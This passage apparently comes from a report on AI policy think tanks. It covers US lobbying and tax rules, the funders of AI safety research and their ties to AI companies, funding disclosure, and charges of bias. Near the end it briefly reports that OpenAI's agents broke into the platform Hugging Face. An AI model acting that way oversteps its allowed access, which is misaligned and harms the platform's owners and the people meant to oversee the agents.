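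When one think tank markets its work aggressively, it can also damage the credibility of others. Suppose there are ten AI policy institutes, and each can gain three points of influence through more aggressive marketing. Each one that does so lowers the credibility of all ten, itself included, by half a point, because officials become a little more suspicious of anything labeled "AI policy". Any single institute comes out 2.5 points ahead by switching, whatever the others do. But if all ten switch, each gains three points and loses five, which leaves it two points worse off than if none had switched.

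The real numbers are unknown. The loss would be smaller if officials could easily tell the institutes apart. Institutes that openly declare their positions make this easier, as Pielke's warning about stealth advocates implies.

Quick, well-packaged briefs also give a think tank less of an advantage than they did in 1973. The Center for Global Development's *The “Triple Threat” Facing Think Tanks* points out that language models can already draft a passable policy brief, and describes a trainer's suggestion that a think tank use them to produce fifty versions for fifty audiences. If every group does this, an aide will have more briefs than she can read and will choose among them by who sent them. The Center also asks whether neutrality is still useful when some policymakers have no interest in evidence. It recommends that think tanks keep their research rigorous and let advocacy groups turn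 it into slogans. AI policy organisations could divide the work in the same way, but officials will treat a think tank and an advocacy group as one organisation if they share staff and a budget.

### Where the comparison fails

Heritage's founders knew who their audience was. AI policy has been less divided along party lines, and people who fear catastrophic risk can find allies and opponents among both Republicans and Democrats. An AI group that copied Heritage would have no party ready to use its briefs, but neither party would have a standing reason to dismiss them. The group could lose that advantage by tying itself to one side.

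AI policy research also relies on fewer funders. Google and Schmidt gave New America $20 million, or roughly $1 million a year over the think tank's life, and its annual revenue was $38 million by 2016. If donations of that size can cast doubt on a whole organisation, an institute that gets most of its budget from one source has a bigger problem, even if the funder never interferes. An official may also see several institutes with the same funder as one voice, even if they reached their conclusions independently.

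The last difference is technical uncertainty. The experts who disagreed bitterly over welfare in 2002 had six years of results from the 1996 law to argue about. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophe, so officials have to rely more on an institute's name, donors and allies when judging its work. The scientific citations that cross party lines in Kim and colleagues' data are also harder to supply on AI catastrophe than on narrower subjects, such as how often a safety test detects a flaw that researchers have planted in a model.

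## How US law separates research from lobbying

US tax law encourages AI policy organisations to divide research and advocacy between two legal entities. Most think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, and in return the charities must limit their lobbying and stay out of elections. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without limit, but its donors get no charitable deduction.

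According to the IRS's *Lobbying* (2023), a charity can lose its tax exemption if lobbying is a "substantial part" of what it does. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that there is very little guidance on what "substantial" means. After charities complained, Congress added section 501(h) in 1976, which lets a charity choose to follow fixed spending limits and precise definitions of lobbying instead. The other charity rules described here apply to charities that have made this choice.

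### What counts as lobbying

The definitions appear in *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, on eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations. Direct lobbying is a message to a legislator, legislative staff or another official involved in legislation that refers to a specific bill or proposal and takes a view on it. Grassroots lobbying is a message to the public that does the same and also encourages people to act, for instance by telling them to write to their senator or giving them the senator's phone number.

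A message that lacks even one of these elements usually isn't lobbying. For example, an AI policy charity isn't lobbying if it gives a state legislator a paper on how often companies' own safety tests miss dangerous flaws, provided the paper takes no position on a particular proposal. It also isn't lobbying if it writes an op-ed that praises an audit bill but doesn't encourage readers to do anything about it. But sending the same op-ed to legislators to win their votes is direct lobbying, unless an exception applies.

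Advice to government agencies mostly falls outside the definition of lobbying. In one of the regulation's examples, a state has passed a law on licensing day care, and an organisation sends the responsible agency detailed proposed rules. This isn't lobbying, because the legislature has already passed the law. An AI policy charity could likewise spend as much as it wanted on advising an agency how to carry out an audit law.

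### Why a report can recommend a bill

Under the regulation, "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" can take a side on a bill without counting as lobbying, so the category covers work by issue advocates as well as honest brokers. The report must give a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to reach their own conclusions. The charity can't send it only to people on one side of the issue or use it to directly urge readers to contact legislators.

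A charity's nonpartisan analysis can name the legislators who haven't made up their minds. Bolder Advocacy's *Nonpartisan Analysis Fact Sheet* (2018), a guide for charities, explains that the exception for nonpartisan analysis still applies because naming them is only an indirect call to action. If the charity adds "call them", it loses the exception.

An issue advocate who wants mandatory audits can therefore publish a report recommending them, provided she treats the evidence fairly and includes facts that hurt her case. These conditions encourage some of the honest broker's habits, but they are much less useful for identifying stealth advocates. A memo called "What the research shows about AI audits" may leave out the value judgement behind its conclusion and still not be lobbying, because it mentions no bill or proposal. So an official can't infer from a report's tax treatment that its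 author has no policy agenda.

A charity can also turn research into lobbying after publishing it. If it issues a report that favours a bill and later mails the report to the public with a letter asking people to write to their senators, the cost of the report may count as grassroots lobbying, but only the part the charity paid in the six months before the mailing. In the regulation's example, an organisation pays $1,000 for a report in January and $500 in February, then first uses it with a call to action on 1 August, so only the $500 counts.

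The charity can avoid this by first distributing the report widely without the call to action. It also faces little risk if an unrelated group uses the report, because the cost then counts as lobbying only if clear and convincing evidence shows that the report was written for lobbying, including evidence that the two groups cooperated. This standard of proof doesn't apply when a sister organisation uses the report.

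### How much a charity may spend

The limit depends on the charity's exempt-purpose spending, which is roughly what it spends on its mission in a year. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the formula. A charity that spends $3 million a year may spend a tenth of that on lobbying:

| Part of the charity's spending | Share it may use for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| **First $500,000** | 20% | $100,000 |
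| **Next $500,000** | 15% | $75,000 |
| **Next $500,000** | 10% | $50,000 |
| **Remaining $1.5 million** | 5% | $75,000 |
| **Total: $3 million** | | **$300,000** |

No charity may spend more than $1 million a year on lobbying, a limit it reaches when its total annual spending is $17 million. Only a quarter of a charity's lobbying allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. A charity with a $300,000 allowance could therefore spend up to $75,000 on grassroots lobbying.

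If the charity spends $340,000 on lobbying, it is $40,000 over its limit and pays a 25% tax on the excess, or $10,000. It can lose its exemption if it lobbies too much over a four-year period. But the $300,000 limit would cover two full-time lobbyists at $150,000 each, and published research that meets the exception doesn't count toward it. A large charity can spend a much smaller share of its budget on lobbying, only 2% if it spends $50 million a year.

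### Why organisations come in pairs

A charity that wants to lobby more can set up a 501(c)(4) organisation. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on charities' lobbying partly because this option exists. The two organisations must be separate legal entities with their own boards and accounts, although the boards may share members. They can share an office and staff if each pays for what it uses. For example, if an analyst spends three days a week on research for the charity and two lobbying for the 501(c)(4), the charity should pay 60% of her salary. If the charity paid her whole salary, tax-deductible gifts would subsidise the 501(c)(4)'s lobbying.

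A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one family or company, can't earmark a grant for lobbying. But it can give general support to a charity that lobbies, and it can fund the non-lobbying part of a project. Under the rules in the IRS's *Treasury Decision 8308* (1990), a foundation may contribute up to $180,000 to a charity's $200,000 project that budgets $20,000 for lobbying.

The rules on elections are stricter. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation (2022), which advises Congress, charities may not take part in political campaigns at all, but other kinds of tax-exempt organisation may. Some 501(c)(4) organisations also work with super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates.

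| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) organisation | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **May it lobby?** | Within limits | Without limit | Exists for elections |
| **May it support candidates?** | No | Yes, if this is not its main activity | Yes |
| **Can donors deduct gifts as charitable?** | Yes | No | No |
| **Must it name its donors publicly?** | Generally no | Generally no | Yes |

Charities must give the IRS the names of their large donors, but 501(c)(4) organisations have had to report only the amounts since 2020. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) explains that the public generally can't see who the donors are in either case. If a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC has to name the organisation, but the public may never learn whose money it was.

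Federal lobbying registration is separate from tax law. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an organisation generally has to register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter (the threshold since 2025) and has an employee who spends at least a fifth of their time lobbying. The act covers contacts with Congress and contacts with senior executive officials about regulations. A charity's advice to a federal agency may therefore count as lobbying under this act even if it doesn't under tax law.

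Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is one half of such a pair. Its *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* describes ARI as the half that does lobbying, advocacy and political work. Its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, does research, education and "issue promotion". Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $3 million over two years to the charity, and a second grant gave ARI the same. ARI has registered as a federal lobbyist, and a filing by ARI PAC (2026) shows that it also has a political action committee.

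The arrangement gives donors a clear choice about what they pay for. It is much less useful to a legislator judging whether the charity's research is independent, because the two organisations share a funder, a mission and part of a name.

### Shared leaders and the AI super PACs

Brad Carson, ARI's president, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. In November 2025 he and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes three super PACs tied to the group. Defending Our Values supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Public First supports both.

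Having a super PAC for each party probably hides the connection from voters, who may see only the name at the end of an advertisement. It won't fool a congressional aide or a reporter, who can look up the parent organisation in a minute. The same is true of a research charity and its lobbying affiliate. Separation protects a reputation best among people who don't know about the connection, but many of the people AI policy analysts want to persuade already know about it.

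Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says in *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* that it takes no money from for-profit corporations, to protect its independence. Public First Action does take corporate money, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. An official who knows that Carson helps lead both groups may doubt that ARI is independent of Anthropic, even if none of the company's money has reached ARI.

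Anthropic (2026) states that Public First Action can use the $40 million only for public education and policy work, and not to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction matters less than it seems to. By the end of June the group had raised $80 million, about $60 million of it from other donors, most of whom it did not have to name. If Anthropic's gift paid for education that the group would have done anyway, it freed other money for elections. A 501(c)(4) also cannot make election work its main activity, so spending more on education allows it to spend more on candidates.

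The restriction also didn't keep Bloomberg Government from describing the February donation as money for candidates in its headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a personal donation in May to Public First, a super PAC that can spend money on elections. Election filings disclosed the donation in July. Five other Anthropic employees together gave the super PAC more than $2 million. Amodei's money is legally separate from Anthropic's, but a legislator targeted by an attack advertisement is unlikely to care about the distinction.

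The largest group on the other side is Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants lighter regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched with $100 million and the backing of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The industry side also uses 501(c)(4) organisations. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) covers one of them, Innovation Council Action, which is supported by David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar when Leading the Future launched. The group planned to publish a scorecard of lawmakers. Whoever compiles a scorecard decides which votes count as good, even though the result can look like research.

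The two networks fought over a House seat in Manhattan in June 2026. Jobs and Democracy spent millions supporting Alex Bores, who wanted states to be able to pass AI safety laws, and Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future, spent millions opposing him. Bores lost. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI's top-donating employees had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, although Brockman wanted him to lose. An analyst's employer may therefore not be a reliable indicator of her politics.

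Outsiders don't always make such distinctions. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. It names Anthropic alongside OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz's founders, although their money went to opposing sides. To a critic of money in politics, Anthropic's support for regulation is another attempt by a company to shape the rules that will govern it.

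Opponents may also suspect a hidden backer where there is none. In 2025 OpenAI used its legal fight with Elon Musk to subpoena Encode, a youth-founded nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused it of trying to imply that Musk was behind all of OpenAI's critics. A list of donors would answer suspicions about hidden backers better than separate boards and accounts, which do little to dispel them.

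Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026) relays a Politico report that Carson will probably run, which could make the problem harder for ARI's sister charity. The charity would have to stay out of his campaign entirely, but Republicans who read its reports might still associate them with a Democratic candidate. Zhang's experiment with Nature suggests how much trust an institution can lose when readers connect it with a candidate they oppose. The charity would be in a stronger position if its leaders had no role in the political groups and it sometimes published findings that those groups disliked.

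### Campaigning without lobbying

A charity can also campaign hard without lobbying. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center, a San Francisco charity, does technical research and has a separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They call the company "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

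*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the Center's supporting charges: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped promises to pause development on its own, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

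This is plainly a campaign, but it isn't lobbying under the tax definitions because the statement names no bill, takes no view on a specific proposal and doesn't ask anyone to contact a legislator. It doesn't support a candidate either. The Center could have spent its whole budget publicising the statement without using any of its lobbying allowance. If it had added "tell your senator to vote for the audit bill", the cost would have counted as grassroots lobbying.

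In Pielke's terms, the statement is open issue advocacy. An official who reads the Center's next study of Anthropic's models will know what the organisation thinks of the company, so he can reasonably check the study more carefully. He should also consider whether each signatory deserves the same suspicion. Huw Price and Stephen Casper both signed, but their arguments about how much evidence regulators should require don't depend on their opinion of Anthropic, and a reader can test them without trusting either man.

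The statement also complicates the complaint, which Crozier reported in September, that groups warning about AI are really allies of Anthropic. Leaders of several prominent safety groups signed the statement, including the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their signatures show that a group can fear catastrophic AI risk and still oppose Anthropic, though they don't show that the groups Crozier wrote about are independent.

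Charities in England and Wales face no formula limiting how much they can lobby. The Charity Commission, their regulator, lets a charity campaign to change the law if this serves its charitable purpose, and even devote all its resources to the campaign for a time. But a charity can't have a political purpose or support a party or candidate. A British AI institute could therefore spend far more of its budget on a bill than an American charity could. If its purpose is education, though, it must present its subject in a balanced way, and it risks action by the Commission if it publishes a one-sided report. In 2019 the Commission gave the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, an official warning over a report on Brexit that it considered too political, but withdrew the warning later that year.

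## Who funds AI policy research and what disclosure achieves

US law generally lets charities keep their donors' names from the public, so officials who want to know who pays for AI policy research have to rely mostly on what funders and research groups choose to publish. Enough of them publish figures to show where much of the money comes from.

### The main donors and their shares in AI companies

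The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. Its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The public entries on its website for all AI safety grants, including policy work, total about $400 million for 2025. Some of this money pays for advocacy as well as research. Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, said in an early account of its aims, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, that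 it wanted to support both research and "practice and influence".

Moskovitz and Tuna also invested early in Anthropic. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, reports that they moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. The transfer is good evidence that they don't fund AI safety to get richer. But if Anthropic's shares rise, they will still have more to give away, and their grantees may get larger grants. Those grantees could therefore have a reason to want Anthropic to do well even if nobody profits personally.

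Jaan Tallinn, who helped found Skype, is another early investor in Anthropic. He pays for most of the grants made through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant data, puts the fund's 2025 grants at $34 million, with 86% going to AI safety. Tallinn has described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. His priorities as a donor include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could cost AI companies money. An official who knew only that Tallinn owned AI shares would probably misjudge what he wants from governments.

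| Funder | AI safety grants (approximate) | Link to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Coefficient Giving** | $400 million in 2025 | Main donors moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle |
| **Survival and Flourishing Fund** | $30 million in 2025 | Main donor invested in Anthropic |
| **OpenAI Foundation** | None in 2025, $250 million expected in 2026 | Owns about a quarter of OpenAI |

Much more may come from people who work at AI companies. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has said it will match the shares that other employees donate, according to Fortune (2026). Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the value of the founders' pledges alone at about $38 billion, based on Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion. The pledges aren't legally binding, and much of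 the money may go to malaria nets and other causes unrelated to AI. But even a tenth of it would be more than nine times what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if AI shares crash, the budget for checking AI companies will shrink too. This could happen just when those companies are tempted to cut corners. A research group can protect itself by keeping reserves or finding donors who made their money outside AI.

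### Companies and governments

AI companies also pay for research directly. In June 2026 Anthropic promised $200 million to help workers displaced by AI, starting with studies of the problems AI adoption creates. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said governments should do their own research on AI's benefits and harms instead of leaving it to the companies.

Companies that want lighter rules also fund policy groups. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that has opposed state AI bills, lists its corporate partners on its website and says they have no vote on its positions. The American Edge Project, which argued that new rules for technology companies would weaken the United States against China, was less open about its origins. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Facebook had supplied its first $4 million. Funders choose groups of this kind for their positions, so the groups don't need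 to change their findings to please a funder.

Government contracts create a different dependence. RAND gets more than half its funding from the US federal government, according to *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), Foundation for Freedom Online's attack on the AI safety field. A RAND analyst therefore has some reason to avoid annoying federal agencies, but that reason is unrelated to Anthropic's share price. An organisation with several funders who want different things may be freer than one with a single well-meaning funder, because it can survive losing any one of them.

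Coefficient Giving accepts that AI safety groups often lack this protection. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it said that it and Good Ventures supplied a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money, and it asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It also said that policy groups need donors who suit their audience, so a conservative group, for example, benefits from donors known to be conservative.

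Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. If a group gets just under half from Good Ventures, each additional dollar from another donor lets it accept about one more from Good Ventures. This limit is useful, but officials should also ask who advised the other donors, because Coefficient advises more than 20 individuals who give to AI safety. A group could get 40% of its budget from Good Ventures and another 40% from donors who followed Coefficient's recommendations, so 80% of its income would depend on one organisation's judgement.

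### What research groups disclose

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, accepts no money from for-profit organisations and relies on philanthropic foundations and individual donors. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $11,510,081 to IAPS over two years, according to a record reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. IAPS can therefore truthfully say that no AI company pays for its work, although Open Philanthropy's main donors have held a large stake in one. Its rule also allows gifts from individuals who work at AI companies.

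Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, will take money that IAPS would refuse, but it publishes the proportions. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, it got 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, 6% from those of OpenAI employees, and nothing from the companies themselves. If those donors gave half as much the next year because their shares had fallen, Transluce would lose 19% of its revenue.

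When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it discloses whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or their employees. Competitors matter because an evaluator with many Anthropic donors might be too harsh on OpenAI as well as too gentle with Anthropic. But in calculating its percentages, Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if she worked there when she gave. If an engineer leaves Anthropic in June and donates some of her Anthropic shares in July, her gift doesn't count towards the 32%, even though she may still own shares worth millions of dollars.

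METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from AI companies. Transformer's own publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses gifts from frontier AI companies and their employees. The Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from frontier AI company employees when Transformer checked in early 2026.

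RAND attaches funding statements to its reports. In reports from the centre that does much of RAND's AI work, these statements have named Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn among the centre's supporters, along with an assurance that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. Readers can use the names to look for possible conflicts of interest, but they have to take the assurance on trust. For example, the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends further research and lists philanthropists among those who could fund it, so the names would interest its readers.

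Partnership on AI was founded by Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM, so its industry ties are obvious. Leibowicz (2025), in *Regulating Reality*, explains that its corporate partners make charitable donations, its nonprofit partners pay nothing, and a growing share of its money comes from philanthropy. Critics have complained that it is too close to industry. Leibowicz replies that most of its partners are civil society groups, many of which want to work with companies. She worked on the projects she studied, so she isn't a detached judge, but she discloses this in the paper.

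Outside groups have tried to score how openly organisations disclose their funding. *Who Funds You?* (Linares, 2022) presents the news site openDemocracy's ratings of British think tanks and campaign groups, from A for the most transparent to E for the least. The grade depends on how fully a group discloses its income, its larger funders and the amounts they gave. In the ratings last updated in March 2024, the Institute for Fiscal Studies got an A, Chatham House a B, the Institute of Economic Affairs a D and Policy Exchange an E.

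The grades measure only how open a group is about its funding. The Fabian Society, which is affiliated to the Labour Party, also has an A. An AI institute that got its entire budget from one AI company could earn an A too, if it named the company and the amount. An official can use the grade to see whether she can check a group's funding, but she still has to check it.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark showed how much damage late disclosure can do. Epoch released the benchmark, which contains hundreds of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models, in November 2024. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch did not add a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark's creation until after that announcement.

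OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known this. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that the organisation had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch had held back a set of them to check that a high score was genuine.

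These were reasonable safeguards, but Epoch told readers about them just after admitting that it had kept its funder secret. If Epoch had announced OpenAI's role and the held-back problems in November, they would have looked like careful planning. The mathematicians lost more than the readers, because some might have refused to help OpenAI if they had known about its role.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money affected Epoch's results. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, well below OpenAI's figure. The results are compatible because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, but a group that wanted to protect its funder would have had little reason to publish the lower score. Epoch's mistake was to sign a contract that stopped it from naming its funder, and other research groups can refuse such terms.

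### What disclosure does to readers and advisers

Disclosure is supposed to let readers correct for bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether they can. Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jar briefly from a distance, but got a suggestion from an adviser who could examine it closely. The researchers paid some advisers more when participants guessed accurately and others more when participants guessed high.

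| Advisers' pay | Did the guesser know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| **For accurate guesses** | Yes | $16 |
| **For high guesses** | No | $20 |
| **For high guesses** | Yes | $24 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated by about $4 when the conflict was secret and by about $8 when it was disclosed. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough, so they were less accurate than if they hadn't known about the conflict, and the advisers earned more. Some advisers may have exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected. Others may have felt that warned listeners could protect themselves, and later experiments by the same researchers found that people think biased advice is less unethical once the adviser has disclosed the bias.

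The result is a warning to AI policy groups, but unlike them, the advisers in the experiment dealt with strangers and had no reputation to lose. A think tank that exaggerated its findings because it had published its donors' names would risk being caught by anyone who checked the findings.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict, but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. A legislator's aide is therefore better off reading about an analyst's funding before they meet than hearing about it from the analyst at the meeting.

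Expert readers don't always respond sensibly to disclosure. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug if they read that industry, rather than the US National Institutes of Health, had funded its trial. They marked down well-designed trials as well as weak ones. By contrast, John and colleagues (2019) found that showing authors' conflict-of-interest declarations to peer reviewers at a medical journal hardly changed the reviewers' ratings.

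The strongest evidence for disclosure is that it discourages advisers from taking on conflicts of interest in the first place. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and their advice was less biased as a result. Disclosure may be having the same effect in AI policy. METR says it has declined donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality", and it would have less reason to do so if nobody could find out who its donors were.

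### Congressional fellows and OpenAI's subpoenas

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers across Washington. Much of the article concerned the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays for technology fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics in the article said the fellows drew attention to distant catastrophes and away from present harms. They also said leading AI companies would benefit from the licensing rules that some of Open Philanthropy's allies favoured. One critic called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

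Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He and a spokesman for Open Philanthropy pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress. Zwetsloot said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy but didn't answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from that organisation.

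Zwetsloot's reply was fair but incomplete. Fellows work for legislators, who can ignore them, and Bordelon had stronger evidence of who paid the fellows than of what they changed. But Zwetsloot should have given the funding figure. When someone claims independence but won't say how much money he gets from a funder, readers usually assume it is a lot.

In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI demanded documents from Encode and at least six other nonprofits. The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had raised fair questions about its funding by filing a brief in the case that supported Musk's side.

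Encode and the Midas Project both said that Musk didn't fund them. Kwon's question was reasonable to ask a group that had filed a brief in the lawsuit, but to learn whether Musk funded a critic, OpenAI did not need to know which congressional offices the critic had contacted. Such broad demands also give small groups a reason to keep their records and donors private, which makes honest disclosure rarer.

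### The charges of autumn 2026

On 17 September 2026, Crozier alleged that Anthropic's allies were behind supposedly independent AI groups. Within days, Foundation for Freedom Online described the field as a system in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) then reported that the president's allies were trying to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

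The Foundation for Freedom Online is right that people with stakes in AI companies fund groups that assess those companies. Much of the rest of its case is guilt by association. For example, it objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, which is irrelevant to whether METR tests models properly.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examines the independence of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. The Forum had published an open letter insisting that evaluators who would work inside AI companies be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman traced the members' funders and their staff's careers, and found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and people move among all three. He then applied METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who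 knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He thinks one would, just as people would distrust a climate evaluator funded by a charity that had grown out of BP and Shell.

Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that the investors have given their shares to charity and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that an evaluator also needs the public to see it as independent, whatever the individuals intend. He is right, and this is a serious problem for organisations that want governments to give them an official role. But public suspicion can be mistaken, and a map of connections can't show whether it is.

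The comparison with oil companies is also imperfect. Coefficient began funding work on AI safety in 2015, six years before Anthropic was founded, so its donors can't have invented the concern to protect their shares. However, donors who sincerely fear AI may still go easy on the company they trust most. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview with Smith (2026), chief executive Alexander Berger denied that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation". He also argued that philanthropy has to pay for outside checks because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

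### Did the money change the findings?

Critics of Anthropic-linked money disagree about which way it biases research. Foundation for Freedom Online thinks it makes research groups exaggerate the danger. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt frontier AI development, thinks it makes them too soft. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. A legislator who learns that a report's author has Anthropic-linked donors therefore can't simply correct for the bias, because he doesn't know whether the report overstates or understates the risk.

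Medical researchers have measured the effect of funding by comparing large numbers of studies. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely to report favourable results than other studies, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. A similar test in AI policy would compare what groups with different funders concluded about the same model or bill. Until someone does this for enough cases, critics can show that a group has a conflict of interest but not how much it affects the group's conclusions.

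Individual cases can still show that funding doesn't always buy agreement. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety more than $9 million in 2022 and 2023, yet in November 2026 the Center organised the statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient, but its *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises political groups that campaign for AI safety and credits the main industry super PAC with naming all its donors. Such cases can't show how often a grantee has softened a sentence or dropped a project without telling anyone.

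It can be hard to judge a single case from an investigator's ties. After OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in METR and Redwood Research, which had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient. A suspicious reader could say that Redwood had a reason to be harsh on Anthropic's biggest rival, or that it had a reason to be gentle because OpenAI had picked it and might do so again. A reader could make either argument without reading the investigation, so anyone who wants to know whether it was fair will have to check the evidence in it.

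A funder can also shape what officials hear without influencing any researcher. Suppose ten analysts apply for grants to study frontier AI. Five think outside audits would make it safe, and five think only a ban on training more powerful models would. If the funder supports only the first five, a legislator will receive five sincere reports in favour of audits and none in favour of a ban. Even if every report names its funder, the legislator won't learn from them that half of the applicants wanted a ban.

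## Jobs, shares and board seats in AI companies

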